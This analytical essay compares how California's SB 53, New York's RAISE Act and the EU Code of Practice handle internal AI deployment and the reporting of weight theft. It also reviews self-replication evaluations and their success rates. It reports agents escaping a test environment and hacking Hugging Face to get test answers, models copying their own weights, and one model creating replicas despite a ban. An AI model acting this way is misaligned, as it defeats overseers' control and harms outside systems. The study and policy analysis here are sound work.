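Counting a model as deployed only from its public release leaves out the time when only the developer's staff had it. Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. A list of released models drawn up at the end of 2022 would therefore have omitted it. Mythos Preview was available internally for at least six weeks before it was announced, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

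The count omits a model until the developer releases it, so the count never includes a model that the developer keeps in-house permanently.

How many models a release-based count misses at a given moment depends on two durations. If a developer releases every model it builds, then on average

unreleased models in use = weeks of internal use before release ÷ weeks between releases.

A developer that releases a model every 13 weeks, and uses each one internally for six weeks before release, has an unreleased model in use a little under half the time. If it used each model internally for six months instead, at the same release pace, it would always have two unreleased models in use.

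### Who counts as inside

Published definitions of internal use differ on who can have access. Stix and colleagues limit it to systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". Acharya and Delaney (2025), quoted by Pistillo, define internal models as those "only accessible to company employees" and perhaps to "a few external experts" chosen by the company.

Suppose a developer has five unreleased models in use and has given an outside testing firm access to three of them. Only two models count as internal on a strict reading of "exclusively", while all five do under the second definition. Oddly, the strict reading would let a developer take a model off the count by giving a single outsider access. A looser reading is possible, since a tester hired by the developer is arguably using the model "for" the developer.

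State laws in California and New York define when a developer deploys a model externally. Under both, to deploy means to "make a frontier model available to a third party", but access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count.

| Who has the model | "Exclusively for the developing organization" | Employees and perhaps a few experts | State laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | Internal | Internal | Not deployed |
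| Contractors who help build the model | Internal if they count as part of the organisation | Unclear | Not deployed |
| Outside evaluators | Not internal on a strict reading | Internal if there are only a few | Not deployed |
| Partner firms that use the model on their own software | Not internal | Not internal | Deployed |

The state laws can be hard to apply to partner firms because these firms may use a model for more than one purpose. Many Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it. Under California's law, this was deployment if they were mainly looking for flaws in their own software, but not if they were mainly testing the model for Anthropic. If it was deployment and the model exceeds the law's computing threshold, Anthropic had to publish a transparency report by the time the partners started using it.

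The start of internal deployment is also unclear. Kwon and Casper, in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, count a system as internally deployed only if it is "functioning, performing tasks, and generating value", which excludes tools still under construction. Developers use some of the time before release for safety tests, so Mythos Preview may have been deployed in this sense for less than the six weeks it was available internally.

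### Which developers the three texts cover

Three legal texts address internal use directly. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The third is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act.

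| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption |
| Annual revenue at which internal-use duties begin | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum |
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the EU rules took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. Meta declined and must show by other means that it complies with the Act, according to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026). The people who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations,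 according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Under both state laws, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, even if it has released nothing. But because of the revenue test, a start-up with $400 million in revenue could run the world's most capable model on its own servers without having any of the internal-use duties. New York's law also applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state.

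### What they require on internal use

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives large developers three duties that concern internal use. Two of them apply to the safety framework that each developer must publish and follow. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally", and how it manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model evades its developer's control.

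The third duty is to summarise "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" for the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

The RAISE Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has almost the same wording, but any schedule other than three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

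Companies that sign the EU Code promise to develop a model, make it available on the market or use it only if its risks are acceptable. They also have to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report describing "how the model has been used and is expected to be used", including any use in developing other models. But they can wait to submit the report until they are about to place the model on the market. If the Code had applied to GPT-4, OpenAI could have waited until the end of its six months of internal use to report that use to the AI Office.

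None of these duties requires a developer to report how many unreleased models it uses, or how many employees or agents use them. Regulators receive incident reports, which have their own definitions, and descriptions of risk.

### Unclear scope

In January 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identified three gaps in these texts and in a proposed federal law: unclear scope, assessments that become outdated as systems change, and regulators' lack of information.

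Kwon and Casper's main example of unclear scope is the word "extensively", which neither state law defines. The amended New York law still does not define it, and Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) lists only the original 2025 act as the source of the Californian section. California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, but only for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

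The missing definition matters less than the paper suggests, because "extensively" applies only to the review before a company starts using a model. The regular summaries cover assessments of any internal use. But a company that considers its use of a new model too limited to require a review may not have an assessment to summarise.

In the EU, it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to internal use at all. The Act covers companies that place a general-purpose model on the market and companies that put an AI system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Staff usually connect a model to tools and company data, which turns it into a system, and a recital of the Act treats a model built into a system in service as if it were on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most models in operational use inside a developer.

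That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". An AI company could describe much of its internal use in those words. Pistillo, whose analysis Kwon and Casper rely on, favours covering internal use but calls the question open. The words "in the Union" also make it harder to apply the Act to a model used only by staff in San Francisco, although the Act has a separate provision for systems whose output is used in the EU.

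### Models that change between reports

Customers expect fixed versions of a model, but a developer can keep changing a model it uses internally. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily in February. Its abilities may be quite different by March, even if no single change seemed important enough to report.

They point out that both state laws let the developer decide when a model has changed enough to require disclosure. The gap is wider than that, because the disclosures are public transparency reports, which a developer has to publish only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. If the model stays inside the company, this duty never applies, however the company defines a substantial change.

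That leaves the regular summaries, which are due quarterly. If six weeks of internal use start at a random point in a 13-week quarter, the chance that a deadline falls within them is 6/13, or 46 percent. More often than not, the company would announce the model before the next summary was due. Kwon and Casper treat the three-month interval as fixed, but a Californian developer can choose a longer one if it is reasonable.

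Companies that have signed the European Commission's Code must update a model's Model Report when its use or its integration into other systems changes materially. This requirement doesn't cover models that have no report yet. For those, the companies promise to run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout development. Each company chooses and justifies its own trigger points, though the Code suggests basing them on factors such as user access or the computing power available to the running model.

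### What regulators and the public can find out

According to Kwon and Casper, regulators need details of internal models, such as training compute, to establish that the law covers a developer, but they can demand those details only from developers it covers. Under the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Department of Energy could request a developer's code and weights, but it would first have to know which developer to ask.

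New York will partly solve this problem by publishing a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. The law requires the statements to include names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the list will show who builds frontier models but not which models they use internally. However, the New York State Senate's text also lets the office decide what else the statements must contain and consider further reporting requirements. The office could therefore ask developers how many unreleased models they are using, without needing a new law. California has no such register.

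Kwon and Casper say that EU regulators mainly receive a high-level safety framework for models that stay internal. This is broadly right, but the AI Office can also learn something about forthcoming models. In the framework, the company has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far. In its reports on released models, it must outline how it plans to develop them over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

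The public will learn much less, because both states exempt the internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. California's annual reports, which begin in 2027, will cover safety incidents and staff disclosures. New York's begin in 2028 and may include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so they could contain a total for internal use.

The state laws also give regulators no independent way to check the summaries, so employees are an important source of information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing risk if they report a serious danger to the public. Kodama and Chen add that California law protects any employee in the state who reports a breach of SB 53. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

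Fines give a large developer little additional reason to be thorough. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to send a summary, which is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue of any company required to send one. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for violations after the first, which is at most 0.6 percent.

### When the users are agents

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its main internal platform. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, with little human help. Counts of users or released models would not show this activity. If 3,000 employees each ran ten agents instead of one, the number of agents would rise from 3,000 to 30,000 with no change in the number of users.

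In a week, 30,000 agents running around the clock work about 5 million hours, as many as 126,000 people working 40-hour weeks. This suggests how far a staff count could understate the use of a model. The comparison doesn't measure output, since an agent may spend an hour waiting for a test to finish or writing code that nobody keeps.

Anthropic's figure is a snapshot, so it does not show how many agents start and finish in a day. An average run of one hour would mean 720,000 runs a day, while an average run of a full day would mean 30,000. The figure also covers only the main platform, and it does not count copies of the weights, because one copy on a server can handle requests from many agents.

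It is also not always clear who the user is. Kwon and Casper describe arrangements in which one AI system decides which others to call on, so a model's immediate user may be another model. What an agent is allowed to do matters too, because ten agents that can start training runs may deserve more attention than a thousand that summarise documents.

An alternative to counting users is to measure the computing power spent running a model. Kwon and Casper suggest that regulation could begin once this passes a set total. Such a threshold would be harder for a company to avoid than one that depends on whether it calls its work research, and the total would grow with the number of agents. However, a company could exceed the threshold by doing a lot of harmless work, or stay below it while a few agents did something dangerous.

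Running 30,000 agents is extensive internal use by any ordinary reading. The state laws do not define "extensive", so it is harder to tell whether the word covers a model that twenty researchers have been trying for two weeks.

### The case against disclosure

Developers have a commercial reason to keep internal use private. Kwon and Casper accept that details about models and how companies build and evaluate them can be legitimate trade secrets, and that transparency laws or a security breach could expose information given to a regulator. Even a bare count could help a competitor. A company that learned its rival had been using an unreleased model since March could guess when the model would be released.

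A developer can also argue that an internal model does not expose the public to anything. Its users are employees the company can identify, working on systems it controls. Under those conditions, weaker safeguards than a public release would need may be reasonable.

The commercial argument is stronger against publication than against confidential reports. California restricts access to the internal-use summaries to officials with "a specific need to know", and New York keeps them exempt from disclosure even after sharing them with another agency. Kwon and Casper note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle sensitive commercial information. A breach would still be possible, but a thief would learn far less from counts of models and agents in use than from evaluation data. Anthropic chose to publish its own agent figure, so it presumably expected little commercial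 harm.

The developers are right about public exposure if it means the number of outsiders who can use the model, which is zero. But a model can also harm people who cannot use it. Developers often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them change code or start training runs. An employee could misuse such a version, or the model could do damage that nobody intended. People outside the company can also sometimes get hold of an unreleased model, as a group did when it reached Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment.

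Reporting takes staff time, and overly broad rules could discourage useful experiments. These are reasons to keep the duties simple, perhaps by using the common reporting format that *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* sets out for all three regimes. They are weak reasons to exempt the companies that the state laws cover, since each has more than $500 million in annual revenue and already has to assess these risks.

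## When a theft of weights must be reported

Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a developer must report a theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury. A company that has signed the EU Code of Practice must report a theft within five days of finding out, even if nobody has been hurt. Official figures based on these reports could therefore differ widely for the same thefts.

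### What counts as an incident

SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury"
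- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and does not happen in an evaluation designed to elicit it

The condition that death or injury must result appears to apply to unauthorised access and modification as well as exfiltration, so unauthorised access alone would not count. All three share one object, the model weights, and the condition follows it. The bill's history also supports this reading. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) listed changes made to address opponents' concerns, including narrowing certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm".

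The amended RAISE Act has the same four categories in the same words (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2026). An Illinois law, SB 315, does too (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

The European Commission's Code requires a report of "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". Its glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage, by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. Unauthorised access to the weights is therefore enough to require a report, even if they are not transferred.

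A company would have only a weak argument for not reporting a theft that has hurt nobody. Another part of the glossary gives priority to the AI Act's own definitions, and Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, so such a theft might not be a serious incident yet. But the Code already has separate entries for those results. If a breach had to cause one of them first, the entry for breaches would add little except a different deadline. The theft of an expensive model might also count as serious harm to property.

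### When the clock starts

The deadlines run from when the developer learns of the theft, not from the date of the theft. The RAISE deadlines come from the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
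| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

In the two states, the 24-hour report goes to a suitable authority such as the police. The EU Code allows five days to report a theft, ten days to report a death, and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

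In Counsel Stack's copy of the law, the ordinary deadline for reporting a theft is 15 days after the developer discovers it. The California committee's summary gives the deadline as 15 days "of the incident", which would make a developer that discovered a theft after 40 days already late.

Under both state laws, the 24-hour deadline applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Kodama and Chen list "incidents posing imminent risk of death or serious injury" as a type of incident with its own deadline, but the laws do not treat such incidents as a separate type. If thieves have copied a model and are preparing an attack with it, the theft has not yet injured anyone, so it is not a critical safety incident and the deadline does not apply.

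Every frontier developer in California must report these incidents, whatever its revenue, but the state can fine only large developers for failing to report.

### One theft under the three texts

Suppose a contractor copies a frontier model's weights from the developer's servers to a private drive on 1 March 2027. Nobody is hurt. The developer discovers the theft 40 days later, on 10 April.

The developer does not have to report this incident in California or New York. It could tell the authorities voluntarily, but both states' forms include a question about why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, and this one does not qualify.

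Under the EU Code, the first report is due by 15 April. It must cover the dates, the chain of events, the resulting harm and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Resolving it means correcting the harm "if possible" and dealing with the wider risks, so the incident can count as resolved while the stolen copy is still missing.

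If the contractor had permission to work with the weights but not to copy them, the developer might argue that no "unauthorised actor" was involved. That argument would be hard to defend, because signatories are to interpret the Code's terms in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, and the Code lists people with existing access among the threats to guard against.

Suppose someone then uses the stolen copy in an attack that injures a person, and the developer learns of the connection on 20 September. The developer must report to New York by 23 September and to California by 5 October. Both states learn of the theft more than five months after the developer did, and only because somebody traced the attack to the stolen copy.

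If a model copies its own weights out and nobody is hurt, whether this must be reported to the two states depends mainly on the clause about deception. A model that disabled an alarm and hid the transfer might meet that clause, but one that used permissions someone had given it by mistake, and hid nothing, probably would not.

A developer might also have to report self-copying because of its own financial loss. Damage to intangible property from a model's escape counts towards the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk, and weights could be worth that much. But it is unclear whether a developer has lost property when the original file is still on its servers. A fall in the value of the company's shares does not count. The contractor's theft could not qualify this way, however valuable the weights, because the model did nothing.

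If an intruder alters the weights without taking them, perhaps to plant a hidden weakness, the state laws treat this as modification but do not require the developer to report it until somebody is injured. Under the EU Code, the developer must report the intruder's access to the stored weights even if nobody is injured.

A rival that distils the model does not take its weights. The state laws therefore do not apply to the distillation, and the EU Code probably does not either, unless the rival also broke into the developer's systems.

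| Event, if nobody is hurt | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A contractor copies the weights | No report | No report | Report within 5 days |
| The model copies its own weights out | Usually only if the deception clause applies, then 15 days | Usually only if the deception clause applies, then 72 hours | Report within 5 days |
| An intruder alters the weights but takes no copy | No report | No report | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious |
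| A rival distils the model | No report | No report | Probably no report |

New York came close to a much broader rule. An earlier draft of the RAISE Act, New York State Senate bill S. 6953-A, covered theft, escape, inadvertent release and unauthorised access of model weights. It also covered "unauthorized use of a frontier model", which could have included distillation through fraudulent accounts. Nobody had to be hurt, but the incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The draft also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, so theft of the distilled model's weights could have counted too.

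JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a similar test in the RAISE Act before its 2026 amendment and lists compromise or release of weights among the reportable events. The New York State Senate bill that amended the act repealed that version and substituted California's definition. The contractor's theft might have been reportable under the old wording if the developer accepted that a copy outside its control was evidence of increased risk.

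### The deception clause in practice

An incident in July 2026 shows how difficult the deception clause is to apply. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents built on two of its models when the agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report this.

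They find each condition of the clause debatable. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or may just have used every available means to complete the task. The evaluation was designed to test hacking, but apparently not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is materially increased catastrophic risk, since the incident injured nobody and caused limited financial damage.

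Arnold and Llerena object that developers often cannot tell whether an incident meets these conditions without the facts a report is supposed to provide. The EU Code's entry for serious breaches fits the incident better because it expressly includes cyberattacks, but it is unsettled how far the EU rules cover models used internally.

### What the official totals would include

Starting on 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the state legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. These will be the state's first official figures. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a due date every January. The law exempts developers' individual reports from public-records requests, but the exemption does not mention the yearly report.

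The law does not expressly require a separate figure for stolen weights, so the office could give one total for all four kinds of incident. New York's yearly reports begin on 1 January 2028. The EU Code contains commitments by companies, so it does not oblige the AI Office to publish a total.

If California's first report shows no thefts of weights, that would be fairly good evidence that no frontier developer knew of a death or injury resulting from one, but it would not show that all the weights were still secure.

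Suppose thieves copy the weights of ten frontier models in one year, and the developers notice six of the thefts. One of those six leads to an injury that the developer knows about, and the other nine thefts hurt nobody. If every developer follows all the rules, California records one theft (10 percent) and the EU's AI Office learns of six (60 percent). Better detection could raise the EU count to ten but would leave California's at one.

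Counting a theft only after it causes harm also makes trends misleading. If someone steals a model in 2027 and the first known injury comes in 2030, the theft cannot appear in California's figures for 2027. When it does appear, readers may conclude that security got worse in 2030.

Even a reportable theft might not appear in California's yearly report. The office may include only incidents it has reviewed, and it must leave out information that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's cybersecurity or trade secrets. Few companies build frontier models, so mentioning a single stolen model might identify the victim, which could give the office a reason to omit the theft.

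A future federal rule could also lower California's count. The state may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own, even if the federal rule doesn't require reports to California. New York has a similar option but requires developers to send its office a copy of each federal report at the same time.

Adding up the figures from California, New York and the EU could count one theft three times, because a theft that injured someone could appear in all three sets of records. Counting reports instead of incidents could make the EU figure too low, because a company may put several similar incidents from the same reporting period into one report.

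### Why a legislature might wait for harm

Requiring death or injury before an event must be reported keeps trivial events out of the count. In a year, a developer might find one real theft and 300 cases in which someone opened a folder of weights because of a mistaken permission setting. If every unauthorised access were reportable, an official reading the 301 reports might miss the theft, and a newspaper could truthfully but unhelpfully report 301 breaches.

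As with reports on internal use, reporting a theft takes staff time and risks leaks, and here the work falls on security staff while they are trying to contain the theft. An injury is also usually easier to establish than an increase in risk, so a rule based on injury would lead to fewer disputes between developers and officials about what counts.

A legislature may also reasonably care more about injured people than about a company's stolen property. The company has strong reasons to pursue the thief, and theft is already a crime.

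These arguments are stronger for excluding mistaken access than for excluding theft. A legislature could require a report whenever someone copies weights without permission, and either exclude accidental access or count it separately. In the invented example, the developer would then file one report instead of 301. Filing would also take little work, because California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

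Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft should be reportable even when it causes no harm. If reporting quickly would interfere with containing an incident, they suggest a simple notice first and a fuller account later. They would reserve the narrow, harm-based categories for more demanding disclosures.

Waiting for harm before requiring a report is especially risky with weights because nobody can recall a stolen copy. A thief can duplicate the file and remove the model's safeguards. The research organisation RAND describes the result as a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the weights. The damage may come years later, and investigators may never connect it to the theft. If they don't, even a fatal attack would lead to no report of the stolen weights under the state laws.

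An early report would let officials investigate while evidence still exists and warn other companies that employ the same contractor, though it cannot bring the copy back. The EU Code notes that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company becomes aware of it, and waiting months longer can only make that worse.

New York's narrow definition also fits poorly with the legislature's stated aim. In the amending bill's findings, the legislature calls timely reports essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The theft of a frontier model is a clear example of an emerging risk, even before anyone is hurt.

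*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a broader federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, under which unauthorized access to model weights would be a critical safety incident even if it caused no harm.

### Thefts that nobody notices

An undetected theft will not be counted under any definition. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer's only sign of a theft may be an unusual transfer in a log. If the thief uses an account that often moves large files, even the log may look normal.

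Because every deadline depends on what the developer knows, a company that finds a theft after a year has as long to report it as one that finds it within an hour, and a company that never looks for thefts has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a risk assessment triggers a duty to report but has no minimum standard, a company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. A duty to report thefts could similarly discourage monitoring unless security rules require companies to monitor.

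The EU Code helps prevent this. Signatories promise to check outside sources such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report incidents. This could uncover a theft when a stolen model turns up online. California also accepts incident reports from the public, including from an outsider who finds a stolen copy. But the office does not have to review these reports, and if the copy has not hurt anyone, the theft would still not be a critical safety incident.

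## Tests of whether an AI system can copy itself

The success rate in a test of self-copying depends heavily on what the testers count as a copy. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5 put a model's weights on a second machine in 20 of 47 runs but never got the copy to answer a request. Its success rate is 43 percent if copying the weights is enough and zero if the copy has to work. The researchers recorded every run, so copies that nobody noticed don't explain the difference.

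Self-replication usually means that an AI system sets up a running copy of itself on another machine without human help. A language model cannot operate a computer by itself, so researchers connect it to an agent program, which carries out the model's commands and returns the results. A complete copy therefore needs the weights, the agent program and the software that runs them.

### A running, separate copy

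In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai required an AI system to create "a running, separated copy of itself" with the same functionality on a device it can access. "Separated" means that the copy keeps working if the original stops. They therefore chose models with downloadable weights, because a copied agent that relied on a closed model such as OpenAI's o1 would stop as soon as OpenAI shut down its server.

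Each of the 32 models had ten trials. The original system ran in one container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer, and had to copy itself into a second container on the same physical server. It received login details for requesting the second container and an instruction to replicate itself, but no procedure to follow. Smaller models had 40 minutes and larger ones two hours. A trial succeeded if the model and the agent program were running in the second container and the agent answered a greeting from a tester.

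Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The best two, built on Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, succeeded in seven trials out of ten. An earlier paper from the same group, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), reported five successes in ten for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and nine in ten for Qwen2.5 72B.

The count of eleven systems that can copy themselves may be too low. A system with a 10 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row and so being counted as unable to copy itself. The count could also be too high. A greeting is a weak test of "the same functionality", because a copy that had lost much of its ability could still answer one.

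### One more replica in a cluster

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a similar definition but a much easier test. The definition requires an agent to deploy "a complete, functional replica of itself" by copying its weights, application code and runtime environment onto other machines or clusters without human supervision. The test only required the agent to launch one new replica in a cluster run by Kubernetes, a program that manages containers across a group of machines.

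Each of these agents ran a service with rising traffic and had to bring its response time back to normal, with an operations manual for guidance. No one told the agents to copy themselves, but adding replicas was a legitimate way to do the task. The lab tested 18 models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and ran ten trials of each of the 21 resulting configurations. Eighteen of the 21 configurations created a replica at least once, and ten did so in every trial.

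Many of these replicas contained no weights. With a closed model, the agent copied only its own program and settings, and the replica called the same model through the developer's API. The lab lacked the hardware to run DeepSeek's open-weight models, so it used an API for those too. All eight API-based configurations created replicas, as did ten of the 13 that ran on local weights.

Even those ten had an easier task than the systems at Fudan. In the lab's published example of a success, the agent only had to raise the number of replicas in Kubernetes from one to two and later to three, and Kubernetes created the copies. The systems that Pan and colleagues tested had to transfer the files, install missing software and start both programs themselves. GPT-4o's 100 percent on the Shanghai test is therefore not a better result than Mistral's 70 percent at Fudan.

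The lab also recorded how often an agent created more replicas than the task needed, which the lab's paper *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the overuse rate. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both created replicas in all ten trials, but Claude never created too many and Qwen always did. The lab's July report had called the success rate "a direct proxy for the level of risk". Zhang and colleagues call it a poor proxy, and the contrast between Claude and Qwen supports that view.

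The overuse rate doesn't show whether an agent had permission to create replicas. In one variant of the test, the instructions banned the agent from consuming or interfering with any cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped creating replicas, but Claude Sonnet 4 still created them in all ten trials. Its overuse rate stayed at zero because it never created more than the task needed. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models stopped replicating altogether, but their table contradicts this.

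The "Aggregate Overuse Count" is also misleading. Its formula adds up all new replicas, including those the task needed, so Claude Sonnet 4 scored 20 over ten trials without any overuse. In a second test, Qwen2.5-72B created replicas in eight of ten trials but scored zero. The count must have left out some replicas in the second test, so the totals from the two tests are not comparable.

In the second test, an automated process kept shrinking the agent's service, and the agent had to keep it available. Full success required a new, separate deployment with at least three replicas that the process could not reach. Eighteen of the 21 configurations created a replica at least once, but only seven ever achieved full success. If the researchers ran DeepSeek's model the same way as in July, six of those seven relied on an API, and only one of the 210 trials combined a separate new deployment with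 a copy of the agent's own weights. That trial was Qwen3-32B's only full success in ten attempts, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the model's reasoning was switched on.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updates the July report, keeping the definition and adding the test with the shrinking service. It lists 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and six of them are closed. An agent can't copy weights it doesn't hold, so ranking all 13 would again compare agents that copied a model with agents that only called one.

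### Scoring the component skills

The UK AI Security Institute scores each skill needed for self-replication separately. According to Air and colleagues' summary, its 2025 RepliBench tests cover four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, setting the model up on new hardware, and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task and needed only one success. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a 6.7 percent chance per attempt gives a 50 percent chance of at least one success in ten.

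Models' success rate in the institute's tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, according to Air and colleagues. The institute also reported that no model had tried to replicate spontaneously in its evaluations. The rise therefore shows a greater ability to replicate when asked, not an inclination to do so.

A model that scores 60 percent on tests of separate skills can have a much lower chance of producing a complete copy of itself, which requires success in every skill. If it has a 60 percent chance of success in each of four areas, and the chances are independent, it will succeed in all four in about 13 percent of attempts (0.6⁴).

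In the runs by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 found the weights every time and copied them in 86 percent of runs. It started the model in 81 percent of the runs where it had copied the weights, and 23 percent of the started models answered requests. The success rates for copying, starting and answering average 64 percent, but only 16 percent of all runs ended with a working copy.

Scores for separate steps are more useful as an early warning than counts of complete copies. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 produced no working copies, and then GPT-5.4 produced one in 33 percent of its runs. The counts gave no sign beforehand that the GPT models were getting closer, but the step scores already showed that GPT-5 could often move the weights.

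### What the May 2026 study counted as success

Air and colleagues counted a run as successful if the copy answered requests, whether or not it could make further copies. They left refusals out of their main rates, but the rates in the last column include them.

| Model giving the commands | Weights copied | Copy answered requests | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
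| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 of 37 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22 of 85 | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 20 of 47 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 of 48 | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
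| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |

Across the ten models, the weights reached the second machine in 186 runs, but the copy worked in only 78. A count of copied files would be more than twice as high as a count of working copies.

Leaving out refusals is reasonable for measuring ability, because a model that refuses may still be able to do the task. But it changes how models compare. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both score 33 percent when refusals are excluded, while over all runs Qwen3.6-27B scores 27 percent and GPT-5.4 scores 15 percent.

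Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their success rates therefore do not measure self-replication in the strict sense. Opus 4.6 succeeded 81 percent of the time, but the agent it set up was weaker and succeeded only 19 percent of the time on the same task. Under Pan and colleagues' definition, none of Claude's 29 successes would count, because the new system was not a copy of Claude.

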